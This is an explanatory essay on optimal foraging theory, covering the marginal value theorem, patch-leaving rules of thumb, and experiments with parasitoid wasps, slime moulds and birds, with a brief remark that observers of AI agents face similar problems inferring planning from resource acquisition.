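# Foraging rules of thumb: how animals come close to optimal intake without planning, and what this suggests about AI agents

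## What an optimal forager would do, and what a rule of thumb is

Optimal foraging theory is the part of behavioural ecology that calculates which feeding behaviour would gain an animal the most under stated constraints. Its first mathematical models appeared in 1966 and dealt with which foods an animal should eat when it meets them and which it should pass over. Ecologists soon turned to where an animal should feed and for how long. Food is often concentrated in patches, such as a flower head for a bumblebee or a rotten log for a woodpecker. The food in a patch runs down as the animal eats, and the animal has to travel to reach another patch. Eventually it has to leave the remaining food and move on, and in simple cases the theory can calculate exactly when it should.

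Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005), in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*, reported that behavioural ecologists credit animals with simple rules that only approximate the best policy. A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a simple procedure that uses a few cues and does not compare the predicted outcomes of alternative actions. A planner uses a model of the world to predict those outcomes and chooses the action with the best one. An animal with a good rule can gather about as much food as a planner would, so an observer who sees only how much it gathered may wrongly infer that it planned. Anyone who watches an AI agent accumulate money or computing time faces the same problem.

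### Decision, currency and constraints

In *Foraging Theory*, Stephens and Krebs (1986) divided the assumptions of a foraging model into three parts. The decision is whatever the animal controls. The currency is the quantity the animal supposedly maximises. The constraints are the facts about the animal and its surroundings that limit how much of the currency it can get.

In the patch problem, the forager decides its residence time, which is how long it stays in one patch before leaving. The article *Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990) gives the currency as the long-term average rate of net energy intake and lists the constraints. A forager cannot search for patches and feed in one at the same time, and it encounters patches one after another, at random. Its total intake from a patch starts at zero and rises, eventually more slowly as the food runs out. The forager is also "completely informed",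 which is a large assumption about what an animal knows.

Energy per unit time is a stand-in for reproductive success. According to Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov's 1977 review, *Optimal foraging*, the early models shared the reasoning that an animal's fitness depends on how efficiently it feeds, and that natural selection has produced animals that feed in ways that maximise their fitness. But the choice of measure, or currency, is a hypothesis that can be wrong. Stephens described experiments in which Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds, a choice between certain and variable food rewards. Birds that were getting enough food to maintain their weight preferred the certain reward, while birds that were getting too little preferred the variable one. An animal that maximises only its average intake should have no preference between rewards with the same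 average. Stephens suggested that the juncos might instead be minimising the chance of falling short of some critical amount, which would make the variable reward a sensible choice for a bird whose average intake is too low to live on.

Stephens thought the word "optimal" was unfortunate because readers take it as a claim about the single best way to forage, which foraging theorists don't make. They calculate an optimum to test an explanation. If the animal does what the calculation predicts, the assumed currency and constraints gain support. Otherwise, at least one assumption needs changing. The mismatch can also reveal the mechanism. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer gave the example of ants that walk home after a winding outward trip. The ants' headings deviate systematically from the straight line back to the nest, and these errors led Müller and Wehner to suggest that an ant averages the angles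 of its outward steps, weighting each by the distance it covered.

The approach also relies on what Hutchinson and Gigerenzer described as a gamble that evolved rules of thumb mimic the best behaviour well enough for the modeller to ignore them. The gamble is usually right at the rough level of accuracy that satisfies behavioural ecologists, but it doesn't explain how the animal does it.

### The marginal value theorem

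Suppose that all patches are alike, that travel from one to the next takes $\tau$ seconds, and that a forager which stays $T$ seconds in a patch takes $g(T)$ units of food from it. One cycle of travelling and feeding then lasts $T + \tau$ seconds and yields $g(T)$, so the long-run intake rate is

$$R(T) = \frac{g(T)}{T + \tau}.$$

If the forager leaves too early, it spends most of its life travelling. If it leaves too late, it spends most of its life searching patches it has nearly emptied. To find the best stay, differentiate with respect to $T$ and set the result to zero:

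$$\frac{dR}{dT} = \frac{g'(T)\,(T + \tau) - g(T)}{(T + \tau)^2} = 0.$$

The fraction is zero only where its numerator is zero, which means that the best stay $T^*$ satisfies

$$g'(T^*) = \frac{g(T^*)}{T^* + \tau} = R^*.$$

Here $g'(T^*)$ is the intake rate in the patch at the moment of leaving, and $R^*$ is the average rate over the whole cycle. This is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976: a forager gains most by leaving a patch when its intake rate there falls to the average rate for the whole environment. (The slope of the numerator is $g''(T)(T + \tau)$. For a gain curve that bends downwards throughout, this is negative, so the numerator crosses zero only once and the crossing is a maximum.)

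An extra second in the patch yields $g'(T)$, while a second of the usual travelling and feeding yields $R^*$ on average. The forager does best to stay as long as $g'(T)$ is greater than $R^*$.

Longer travel lowers $R^*$, so the forager should stay longer in each patch and take more food from it. If the habitat contains several kinds of patch, the forager should leave all of them at the same intake rate, which means taking more food from the rich ones.

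To apply the theorem directly, an animal would have to know the gain curve for each kind of patch, the travel time, and $R^*$. Knowing $R^*$ is especially problematic because it is the average rate that the best policy achieves, and Hutchinson and Gigerenzer asked how an animal could know it without already knowing the best policy. In *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, Green (2004) rightly notes that Charnov's result specifies when a forager should leave a patch but not how it should decide to.

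### A worked example

Take a patch with 100 units of food and the gain curve $g(T) = 100(1 - e^{-T/10})$, with $T$ in seconds. At every moment the forager's intake rate is one tenth of the food still in the patch, so it gets 10 units a second on arrival and 5 units a second once half the food is gone. The condition for the best stay becomes

$$e^{T/10} = 1 + \frac{T + \tau}{10},$$

which has no tidy solution but is easy to solve numerically. With 5 seconds of travel the best stay is about 8.6 seconds. The forager then earns 4.24 units a second and walks away from 42 uneaten units. With 20 seconds of travel the best stay is about 15 seconds, the forager earns 2.22 units a second, and it leaves only 22 units behind.

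| Stay in each patch | Units per second, 5 s travel | Share of maximum | Units per second, 20 s travel | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 3.66 | 86% | 1.37 | 62% |
| 8.6 s | 4.24 | 100% | 2.02 | 91% |
| 12 s | 4.11 | 97% | 2.18 | 98% |
| 15 s | 3.88 | 92% | 2.22 | 100% |
| 17.2 s | 3.70 | 87% | 2.21 | 99% |
| 30 s | 2.71 | 64% | 1.90 | 86% |

A forager that has no sense of distance and leaves every patch after 12 seconds gets about 97% of the maximum intake when travel takes 5 seconds and about 98% when travel takes 20, even though the best stay is nearly twice as long in the second habitat. People, rodents and monkeys all overstay, which means they remain in a patch longer than the theorem's optimal time. This also reduces intake fairly little. With 5 seconds of travel, staying twice the best time lowers it by about 13%.

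A crude rule can do well because $R$ changes little near its peak. As at any smooth maximum, the slope there is zero, so a small error in either direction lowers $R$ very little, and the loss grows roughly as the square of the error. With 5 seconds of travel, leaving one second late lowers $R$ by about 0.3%, and leaving two seconds late lowers it by about 1.2%. Any stay between roughly 5.5 and 13 seconds gives about 95% or more of the maximum.

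I would expect flatness to explain part of the theory's uneven record, although nobody can read that off the record itself.

 

Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, though about 64% of the studies had not set out to test a quantitative prediction. The broad prediction, that animals stay longer in a depleting patch when the next one is farther away, held in almost every test; in 1990 Stephens knew of two exceptions. An animal that leaves a few seconds earlier or later than predicted loses so little that natural selection against the error is weak. The broad trend is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Stephens noted following McNamara, any model in which animals maximise a rate would predict it.

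Some errors in how long a forager stays do reduce its intake substantially. With 20 seconds of travel between patches, a 4-second stay loses 38% of the possible intake. The example also assumes that all patches are alike, so the forager can only get the length of its stay wrong. In *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, Green (1989) analyzed a case in which patches of the same size differ in what they contain. Large patches held 5 prey on average and small ones 2.5, but the prey were so unevenly spread that about three in ten large patches were empty. The best possible forager finds 8.07 prey per unit of time. A forager that uses the rule for large patches in small ones too finds 7.98, about 1% less. A forager that ignores what it has found so far in the patch finds 4.60, about 43% less.

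The loss is large because the average gain curve gives the forager no reason to leave a patch early. Averaged over all patches, prey in Green's example turn up at a steady rate until the forager has covered the whole patch, so the curve is a straight line. The forager can tell that a patch is bad only from its run of finds there. It can therefore lose much more by ignoring a cue than by using a somewhat inaccurate number in its rule.

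### Four rules for leaving

Stephens listed four kinds of leaving rule that biologists had proposed:

- **Fixed number:** leave after a set number of finds.
- **Fixed time:** leave a set time after arriving.
- **Giving-up time:** leave when a set time has passed since the last find.
- **Rate threshold:** leave when the current intake rate falls to a set value.

A forager using a fixed-number rule must count its finds, and one using a fixed-time rule must track the time since it arrived in the patch. A giving-up-time rule requires it to track the time since its last find. A rate-threshold rule is more demanding because the forager must keep a running estimate of how fast it is getting food. None of the four rules requires a map of the habitat or a prediction about the next patch.

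In the uniform example with 5 seconds of travel, all four rules can produce exactly the same behaviour, so an observer could not tell from the departures which one the forager was using. The best time to leave is after 8.6 seconds, when the forager has taken 57.6 units, the gap between one unit and the next has grown to just under a quarter of a second, and the intake rate has fallen to 4.24 units a second.

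If the forager finds a single patch with twice the food, the optimal stay under the theorem is about 15.5 seconds, until its intake rate there falls to 4.24 units a second. The fixed-number forager leaves after 3.4 seconds, with most of the food still there, and the fixed-time forager leaves after 8.6 seconds. A forager using a rate threshold leaves at the right time, and one using a giving-up time does too if food arrives smoothly.

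Green pointed out that when a predator catches one animal at a time, its total intake rises in steps and is flat between catches, so it has no "current rate" to read off. The forager has to infer a rate from a few intervals between catches, some short and some long by luck. Which rule then yields the most food depends on how the food is distributed across patches. Even a perfectly estimated rate is sometimes the wrong basis for deciding when to leave. Green noted that a forager gains information as well as prey while it searches, so it may do better by staying a little in a patch that looks poor, especially at the start, to find out whether it really is.

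Animals may also combine rules. Stephens reported an experiment in which Kamil, Yoerg and Clements gave blue jays a rich patch that delivered a set number of prey and then nothing, alongside a poor patch that never ran out. Every jay was tested with three, six and nine prey in the rich patch, often staying on one of these treatments for up to two months. Within a treatment, the best policy was to count prey up to the set number and then switch to the poor patch. The jays seemed to use a mixture of counting and giving up after a run of bad luck. Kamil and his colleagues defended the mixture as safe but flexible, because a bird that only counted would never discover that the rich patch had become richer, and one that relied only on runs of bad luck would sometimes leave too early.

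### What sets the threshold

Of the four rules, the rate threshold looks most like the marginal value theorem, but it satisfies the theorem only if the threshold equals $R^*$. A forager with the right threshold for 5 seconds of travel, 4.24 units a second, still leaves each patch after 8.6 seconds if it moves to a habitat with 20 seconds of travel, and it loses about 9% of its possible intake there. A forager that moves from 20 seconds of travel to 5 and keeps its threshold of 2.22 loses slightly less. In both habitats, the 12-second clock does better than the wrong threshold.

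Eliassen (2009) observed that the classic models often do not explain how a forager can arrive at the optimal behaviour. The right number could come from evolution, learning or calculation.

An animal can inherit a threshold shaped by natural selection, so it doesn't need experience to set one. This threshold will suit the conditions in which the animal's ancestors fed. If those conditions change, natural selection takes generations to adjust the threshold.

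Learning is quicker, and it can work without a model of the world. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer cited a simple iterative procedure, due to McNamara and Houston, by which an animal might learn the average rate while foraging efficiently. The uniform example shows how an iteration of this general kind can work. Suppose the forager starts with a threshold of 1 unit a second, which is far too low for 5 seconds of travel. It stays 23 seconds in each patch and averages 3.21 units a second. When it adopts that average as its new threshold, it leaves after 11.4 seconds and averages 4.15. After one more update, it leaves after 8.8 seconds and averages 4.24, which matches the maximum to two decimal places. The forager only compares its present intake rate with its past average, without knowing the gain curve or the travel time and without predicting anything.

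Learning does not always help, however. Stephens modelled a forager choosing between a steady, mediocre resource and one that switches between good and bad. When the varying resource's current state did not predict its next one, the forager did best to ignore its experience and stick with whichever resource was better on average. Learning helped more when each state lasted longer. Similarly, a forager whose journeys between patches vary at random would gain little by adjusting its threshold to the last trip.

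A planner needs to know the correct gain curve and travel time. It can then calculate the 15-second stay before its first journey in the new habitat, whereas a learner must visit some patches first.

### Good or bad only in an environment

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer belonged to a research group that studied heuristics in people. In the group's best-known example, the task is to judge which of two German cities is larger from cues such as whether each has a university or a football team in the top league. The Take The Best heuristic is to check the cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and choose based only on the first one that differs between the cities. Its predictions were about as accurate as, or better than, those of multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together.

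One reason is that a simple rule has few adjustable numbers, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample. The other is the relative weights of the cues in the city data. Take The Best does well where each cue carries much more weight than the next. Where all the cues matter about equally, a heuristic that just counts the cues in favour of each option does better. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer concluded that a heuristic is "neither good nor bad per se", since heuristics can be ranked only for a specified environment and measure of success.

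The same holds for foraging rules. Bumblebees working a flower head remember only their last few visits, so the longer they stay, the more often they return to flowers they have already emptied. Goulson proposed that leaving after two empty flowers is a good solution, which matches what the bees do. The rule depends on bees having short memories and on flowers staying empty for a while.

A rule can also perform poorly in a setting that played no part in its evolution. Laboratory animals often choose a small immediate reward over a larger delayed one, even when the trials are timed so that waiting would bring more food overall. Stephens and Anderson suggested that this preference comes from a rule that maximises short-term gain. The rule works when an animal is deciding whether to leave a patch, because the choice that raises its short-term rate of intake also raises its long-term rate. This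 explanation is plausible, but Hutchinson and Gigerenzer warned that a rule's good fit to an environment does not prove that the rule evolved there.

They also suggested that a giving-up-time rule might beat the calculated optimum in the wild, because the calculation is optimal only for a simplified model whose parameters the animal does not know. But they reported that when Baum and Grant gave real hummingbirds the same task as a series of simulated simple rules, the birds did better than every rule in two of three model environments. Biologists may not have thought of the right simple rule, or the birds may have been doing something more complicated.

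### The same result by another method

Planner-like acquisition means gathering about as much as a planner with a correct model would, by whatever mechanism. Intake figures alone therefore cannot show whether a forager planned. A forager using the 12-second clock gathers 97% as much as a planner without any representation of the next patch.

Studies reviewed by Hutchinson and Gigerenzer suggest that a fielder catches a ball by watching it and adjusting running speed so that its image keeps rising at a constant speed. The fielder then arrives at the same time as the ball, without having computed its trajectory. Fielders who use this rule miss some balls that they could have caught by sprinting to the landing point. The rule also predicts details that a trajectory calculation does not, such as catching the ball on the run.

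Researchers use details of this sort to tell methods apart. The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* builds its nest from hexagonal cells, and up to the 15-cell stage observers have found only 18 arrangements. Economy of material would allow 155, and some of the 18 are not the most compact. Karsai and Pénzes explained all but one of the 18 with a rule that places each new cell where the summed age of the existing walls is greatest. The exception looks like a small slip in carrying out the rule.

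Another approach is to change the environment and watch how the forager first responds. If the journey between patches gets longer, a forager with a fixed clock will carry on as before, while one that tracks its average intake will gradually stay longer over several visits. A planner that has noticed the longer journey can adjust in the next patch. An immediate adjustment doesn't prove planning, though, because a forager with the rule "stay longer after a long trip" can make it too, using one extra cue and no prediction.

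## Parasitoid wasps and slime moulds: leaving rules in very simple foragers

A parasitoid wasp lays its eggs in or on another insect, the host, and the larvae feed on the host until it dies. The adult female searches for hosts much as other animals search for food. Hosts usually live in patches, such as a rotting fruit full of fly larvae, and the longer she stays in one, the fewer unused hosts are left. *Venturia canescens*, the wasp in the best-known model of this behaviour, does not need to know what the next patch contains. Her reaction to a smell fades, and each egg she lays partly restores it.

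*Genetic variation in patch time allocation* (1999) notes that a female parasitoid usually cannot find enough hosts in her lifetime for all her eggs. Time limits her egg-laying, so she faces the same patch problem as a feeding animal, with eggs laid instead of food as the gain. Waage (1977), in *Behavioural Aspects of Foraging in the Parasitoid Nemeritis Canescens*, considered parasitoids ideal for studying foraging because finding more hosts directly increases a female's number of offspring. A songbird's energy intake is a much less direct measure of its reproductive success.

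Eggs are also an imperfect currency. In *Leptopilina heterotoma*, a wasp that attacks fruit fly larvae, only one adult can emerge from each host. *The Drosophila-parasitizing wasp Leptopilina heterotoma*, a review by Quicray, Wilhelm and colleagues (2023), reports that a second egg in the same host has about a 40% chance of survival if it is laid within three hours of the first, and none if it is laid more than a day later. A wasp can also run out of eggs, as a few of Waage's apparently did after about two hours of foraging. When her supply is limited, laying eggs faster is no longer the obvious goal.

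### Waage's model

Waage worked with the wasp *Venturia canescens*, which older papers call *Nemeritis canescens*, and caterpillars of the Indian meal moth. The caterpillars feed out of sight and leave a scented secretion in their food. Waage defined a patch as the area with this scent. He published the model in 1979, but the thesis contains the experiments behind it.

A wasp that walks onto the scent slows down and starts probing with her ovipositor, the tube she lays eggs through. She turns back when she loses the scent at the edge of the patch. This response weakens over time, and once it has gone she walks off. A stronger scent, which normally means more caterpillars, keeps her there longer.

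Laying an egg also lengthens her stay. At one scent strength, wasps that laid no eggs stayed an average of 12.8 minutes, while wasps that laid one egg on arrival stayed 22.7. To test whether an egg prolongs searching even without the scent, Waage removed the scent immediately after a wasp had either laid an egg or merely probed. He found no significant difference in how long she kept searching. He tested only six wasps, but the result supports his view that laying an egg slows the fading of her response to the scent.

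Waage let twelve wasps lay five eggs in about three minutes and another twelve lay five over about fifteen minutes. The fast group stayed on the patch for 22.8 minutes, no longer than wasps that had laid a single egg, and the slow group stayed for 34.9. If every egg added a fixed amount of time, both groups would have stayed much longer than the wasps that laid one egg. However, these figures count a wasp as gone once she has been off the patch for a minute. With a 14-second cut-off, the two groups hardly differed, so the evidence that timing matters is suggestive at best.

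He put the pieces together in one equation for the wasp's responsiveness $r$, her tendency to turn back at the edge:

$$r(t) = aP + \sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i - bt.$$

Here $P$ is the strength of the scent and $a$ converts it into an initial tendency to stay. That tendency falls at a steady rate $b$ as the time $t$ since arrival increases. The $i$-th egg raises it by $I_i$, which has its full value only if enough time has passed since the previous egg. The wasp leaves when $r$ falls to a threshold $r^*$, so her residence time is

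$$T = \frac{aP + \sum I_i - r^*}{b}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, the scent sets $r$ at 10, $r$ falls by 1 a minute, and the wasp leaves when $r$ reaches 0. The first egg adds 6 to $r$. Each later egg adds 1 for every minute since the previous egg, up to a maximum of 6.

| Minute | Event | $r$ before | $r$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wasp enters the patch | – | 10 |
| 3 | First egg | 7 | 13 |
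| 5 | Second egg, after a 2-minute gap | 11 | 13 |
| 16 | Third egg, after an 11-minute gap | 2 | 8 |
| 24 | Wasp leaves | 0 | – |

If she had laid no eggs, she would have left after 10 minutes. She left 8 minutes after her last egg, although she had earlier gone 11 minutes without laying one. A wasp with a giving-up time of 8 minutes would have left at minute 13 and missed the third host. The wasp in the table stayed because the scent and her first two eggs had raised her tendency to stay, and it was still high.

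### Leaving at the same rate without measuring it

The marginal value theorem requires a forager to leave every patch in a habitat at the same rate of gain. Waage tested this with patches of 1, 4, 8 and 16 caterpillars, using at least twelve wasps at each density. During the first three minutes, wasps laid eggs much faster in the denser patches. During the last three minutes, the rates were nearly identical, except possibly in the single-caterpillar patch, because the wasps had stayed longer where there were more caterpillars.

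The records of individual wasps count against simple versions of the idea that a wasp leaves when its rate of egg-laying falls to a threshold. Many wasps left after a shorter gap in egg-laying than one they had already stayed through. Others stayed for several minutes after their rate had fallen to the level at which they eventually left. Waage concluded that short-term changes in the rate of egg-laying did not by themselves determine when a wasp left. His computer simulation of the model also produced similar final rates across patches, even though the simulated wasp had no rate threshold.

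However, this only partly matches the theorem, which also requires the shared final rate to equal the average for the whole habitat, including travel. Equal rates on a set of single visits do not establish that. *Optimal foraging by parasitoid wasps* (1978) compared more of the wasps' behaviour, including giving-up times and the density of healthy hosts left behind, with an optimal foraging model and reported "an encouraging measure of agreement". This is good evidence that the wasps left at sensible times, but it does not show how close they came to laying the greatest possible number of eggs.

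Waage also looked for signs that wasps adjust to the habitat, which should make them leave a patch sooner after visiting a rich one. Wasps that had visited a patch of 1, 8 or 16 caterpillars stayed about as long on a patch of 4 as wasps that had visited no patch before, but visits varied too much in length for Waage to draw a firm conclusion. The only apparent effect was a shorter stay when both patches held 4 caterpillars. Waage suggested that the wasp had become used to that strength of scent. This could help her avoid a patch she had just searched, without any memory of where it was.

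In a longer experiment, 14 wasps each foraged among six patches, two with 1 caterpillar, two with 4 and two with 8. One optimal foraging model predicted that they would visit the richest patches first. The wasps visited the patches in no detectable order, but they spent more time in the richer ones. The patches were close together, which may have made it hard for the wasps to pick one out from a distance. A wasp that arrives at patches haphazardly can still do fairly well if she spends more of her time in the richer ones.

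### When a find should hasten departure

In Waage's model, each egg makes the wasp more likely to stay, which biologists call an incremental rule. Under a decremental rule, each egg makes her more likely to leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wasp's tendency to stay starts at 20 and falls by 1 a minute and by another 4 with every egg. She leaves at minute 12 if she lays eggs at minutes 3 and 5, and at minute 20 if she finds nothing.

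Whether it is a mistake for the wasp to stay longest where she has had least success depends on how the hosts are spread among patches. Iwasa, Higashi and Yamamura worked out how the best leaving rule changes with that spread in *Prey distribution as a factor determining the choice of optimal foraging strategy* (1981). If every patch holds about the same number of hosts, each find means that one fewer remains, so the wasp should leave sooner. If hosts are clumped, with few in many patches and a great many in some, a find suggests that she has landed in a rich patch, so she should stay longer. If hosts are spread at random, which falls between these cases, finds give no information about how many hosts remain, and the best rule is to leave after a fixed time.

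The random case is the surprising one, and a short calculation shows why it holds. Let patches contain $m$ hosts on average. A wasp searches at random and does not count a host twice, and after some time each host has a probability $q$ of still being unfound. She has found $n$ so far. The expected number remaining is

- **Even spread, exactly $m$ in every patch:** $m - n$
- **Random spread (a Poisson distribution):** $mq$
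- **Clumped spread (a negative binomial distribution):** $mq\,\dfrac{k+n}{k+m(1-q)}$

The number $k$ measures clumping, and smaller values mean stronger clumping. In the random case, $n$ drops out because a wasp that has found many hosts probably started with more, and the extra hosts exactly offset the ones she has used.

With an average of eight hosts, half the searching done ($q = 0.5$) and strong clumping ($k = 1$), the formulas give these expectations:

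| Hosts found so far | Left if spread evenly | Left if spread at random | Left if clumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 5.6 |

All three wasps expect four more hosts after finding four. Two further finds should make the wasp in the even habitat more ready to leave and the wasp in the clumped habitat more ready to stay. Green's example of very unevenly spread prey shows how much intake a forager can lose by ignoring such information.

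A wasp does not have to do this algebra, because natural selection could build the typical spread of hosts into the rule by setting the direction and size of the change that follows each egg.

Waage's rule does not exactly match the calculation, though. Under random search, only the number of finds and the time spent searching matter, not whether the finds came in a burst or at intervals. If Waage's wasps really do stay longer after laying five eggs at intervals than after laying five in quick succession, they are responding to timing, which does not affect the calculation.

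### Do related species use the predicted rule?

Fruit fly larvae provide a reasonable test of the clumped case. Dufour, Louâpre and colleagues (2012), in *When Parasitoid Males Make Decisions*, describe them as clumped in fermenting fruit and sap. Female *Asobara tabida*, which attack these larvae, use an incremental rule. *Leptopilina heterotoma* hunts in the same kinds of places, and Quicray and colleagues report that it stays longer when it smells hosts, encounters them or lays eggs in them. It leaves sooner when the gaps between eggs are long or when it often meets hosts that are already parasitised. So two wasps from different families stay longer after finding hosts, as the theory predicts.

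Dufour and colleagues extended the test to male *Asobara*, whose resource is unmated females. They glued two virgin females to hairs by one leg each, so that the females could move but not leave the patch, and then released a male. Across 16 males, mating with a virgin cut the tendency to leave at any given moment to about 2% of what it would otherwise have been. The estimate is imprecise (a rough 95% interval from the reported statistics runs from 0.1% to about 30%), but the direction of the effect is clear. Mating again with an already mated female had no detectable effect, which makes sense if the male gains little from it.

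However, the males did not follow the first step of Waage's model. Traces left by females drew them into a patch, but they did not stay significantly longer where more females had been. Males stayed an average of 128 seconds where one female had walked and 157 seconds where ten had. Dufour and colleagues suggested that the surface might already have been saturated with scent, or that females move around too much for their traces to be reliable.

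*Aphidius rhopalosiphi*, another parasitoid, is harder to fit into the scheme because it switches between incremental and decremental rules with experience. The spread of hosts can fully explain this only if the wasp learns from experience which kind of habitat she is in. Dufour and colleagues list two other influences. An incremental rule suits high-quality resources and foragers with unreliable information on arrival, while a decremental rule suits poor resources and foragers that already have a reliable estimate. Having three possible explanations makes it easy to account for either rule after observing it.

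*Anaphes listronoti*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in those of the carrot weevil, may use the decremental rule. In *The effect of temperature on host patch exploitation by an egg parasitoid*, Augustin, Boivin and colleagues (2021) placed each female alone on a grid of 16 fresh weevil eggs at one of five temperatures, from 15.9 to 32.8°C. They filmed her for three hours or until she had been off the patch for two minutes. Using the 81 females that had produced at least one daughter, they estimated how various events changed a wasp's chance of leaving at each moment.

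Warmer wasps left sooner, but the cues associated with leaving stayed largely the same. At the four higher temperatures, wasps were more likely to leave when they were laying eggs faster. At the three middle temperatures, they were also more likely to leave when they were rejecting hosts faster. No cue had a clear effect at 15.9°C, but only four females at that temperature qualified for the analysis. Augustin and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a decremental rule, which would suit a species whose host patches are all of similar quality.

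This is weaker support for the rule than it first appears. If each egg made a wasp readier to leave, the number of eggs she had laid should also have predicted her departure, but it did not at any temperature. A wasp that lays eggs quickly also runs short of fresh hosts early, so several different rules could lead her to leave early. Since every patch held 16 hosts, the experiment could not show whether the rule depends on how hosts are spread across patches.

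A leaving rule can lose one of its cues at high temperatures. *Anaphes* females usually recognise a used host by touching it with their antennae. At 32.8°C they relied more on inserting the ovipositor, which takes about 14 times as long on average, and their rejection rate no longer predicted when they left. They also parasitised fewer hosts than expected from their walking speed. At the cooler temperatures they parasitised more than expected, and Augustin and colleagues suggested that keeping the same leaving rule might have helped to stabilise their performance.

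### Leaving rules without a brain

Slime moulds follow similar rules without a nervous system. In *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within-patch experience to decide when to leave* (2015), Latty and Beekman studied two species, both giant single cells that creep over surfaces and engulf food. They removed the chemical cues that normally indicate a patch's quality, so a mould's main source of information about the food in a patch was what it had eaten there.

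*Physarum polycephalum* stayed longer in a patch after engulfing a high-quality piece of food, and a low-quality piece had a much smaller effect. *Didymium bahiense* also stayed longer after engulfing food, regardless of its quality. *Physarum* tended to stay longer in dark patches, which are safer for a slime mould, while light had no effect on how long *Didymium* stayed. Both species therefore behaved incrementally, staying longer after eating, as Waage's wasp did after laying an egg.

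In a habitat with good and poor patches, a mould following the *Physarum* rule should stay longer where the food is better. A mould following the *Didymium* rule would stay just as long in a poor patch, which could reduce its intake if better food were close by but would be harmless if most patches were alike. Latty and Beekman compared how long the moulds stayed, but did not compare their intake with the best possible. Their study therefore shows that a cell without neurons can use a leaving rule, but not how close that rule brings it to the optimum.

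## Great tits, starlings and woodpeckers: birds tested against the optimum

Researchers have often tested patch-leaving models on birds because, as Dunning (1988) pointed out in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, birds are easy to observe and do well in captivity. In the classic experiments, the researchers laid out the food themselves, so they could work out what an ideal forager would do and compare the birds with it. Latty and Beekman did not make this comparison for their slime moulds. The birds usually came close to the ideal, but it is much harder to say what rule they were using.

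### Chickadees and the constant giving-up time

Krebs, Ryan and Charnov (1974), in *Hunting by expectation or optimal foraging*, let black-capped chickadees search a large aviary for small pieces of mealworm hidden in artificial pine cones. Each group of cones was a patch. The experiment compared Charnov's model with Gibb's older idea of hunting by expectation, in which a bird learns how many prey a patch usually holds and leaves once it has found that many.

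The chickadees' giving-up time, which is the time between a bird's last catch in a patch and its departure, was the same for all types of patch within an environment. It was shorter in environments where the birds caught prey faster on average. Krebs and colleagues concluded that this agreed with Charnov's model, since a bird that leaves every patch at the same intake rate might be expected to tolerate the same gap between catches in each. The birds did not hunt by expectation, because even after a long series of patches with the same number of prey in each, they did not learn to expect that number. They did not seem to learn to spend a fixed time in each patch either, although the data on this were less clear.

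But the rule the birds failed to learn is probably the best one for those identical patches. Green noted that, in the analysis by Iwasa and his colleagues, leaving such patches after a fixed number of prey works better than leaving after a fixed time or a giving-up time, if the forager searches at random. The giving-up-time rule is the best of the three when prey are strongly clumped, and even then a more complicated rule does better. The chickadees' behaviour therefore counts against Gibb's hypothesis but doesn't show that they foraged optimally.

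In 1982 McNair objected more generally that the best giving-up time need not be the same in every patch. Suppose half of the plain clusters of cones contain food, four fifths of the dark clusters do, and a bird can tell the two kinds apart. In a cluster with food, each cone has an even chance of holding a piece, so each empty cone the bird finds halves the odds that the cluster has food. In a plain cluster the odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 8 after three empty cones. In a dark cluster they start at 4 to 1 and take five empty cones to fall that far. A bird that tolerates the same number of empty cones in both kinds will leave the dark clusters too early or the plain ones too late.

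The longer giving-up times in poorer environments are also weak evidence for any particular rule. If prey turn up at random about every 10 seconds, a bird that leaves at moments unrelated to its catches will leave, on average, about 10 seconds after its last catch, or about 20 seconds after it if prey turn up every 20 seconds. The constant giving-up time within an environment is better evidence, because a bird leaving at random moments would tend to have shorter giving-up times in richer patches.

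The experiment therefore made counting unlikely, but it did not show that the birds timed the gap since their last catch. Green was harsher, complaining that Krebs and his colleagues did not know how prey were distributed in the birds' natural habitat or what the optimal solution was to the problem they had set.

### Woodpeckers on empty trees

Lima (1984), in *Downy Woodpecker Foraging Behavior*, gave free-living woodpeckers a problem with a clearer solution. He set up 60 wooden dowels as artificial trees, each with 24 holes covered with tape. Some trees were empty and the rest held a fixed number of pieces of sunflower seed. All the trees looked the same, so a bird had to open holes to find out which kind it was on. Lima tested the birds in three such environments.

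In the environment that Green later analysed, 60% of the trees were empty and 40% had seed in exactly 12 of their holes. The birds usually searched each tree from the bottom up. If they found seed in the first few holes, they searched all or nearly all of the rest; otherwise they left. Their behaviour resembles this rule: leave if the first $k$ holes are empty, and search the whole tree if any of them holds seed.

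To find the best $k$, let $q_k$ be the chance that the first $k$ holes of a stocked tree are all empty. Moving to another tree takes about as long as opening four holes. The average number of pieces found in the time it takes to open one hole is then

$$R(k) = \frac{0.4 \times 12\,(1 - q_k)}{k + 0.4\,(24 - k)(1 - q_k) + 4}.$$

The numerator is the average number of pieces per tree. The denominator adds up the time spent on the first $k$ holes, the remaining holes in the stocked trees that the bird recognises, and the journey. The table gives the results as shares of the best possible forager's intake, which is 0.303 pieces per unit of time.

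| Empty holes before leaving | Chance that the tree is stocked | Pieces per unit of time | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.250 | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.288 | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.295 | 98% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.293 | 97% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.286 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.278 | 92% |
| Always search all 24 | – | 0.171 | 57% |

The best possible forager also counts its finds. If it finds nine pieces in the first nine holes, it leaves, because only three pieces remain in the other 15. If a bird doesn't keep count, its intake is only about 2% lower.

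The model predicted that the birds in this environment would always leave after three empty holes, but the number varied a good deal from visit to visit. Green's figures for the spread imply an average of about 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. Lima found that the most common number matched the prediction in two of the three environments.

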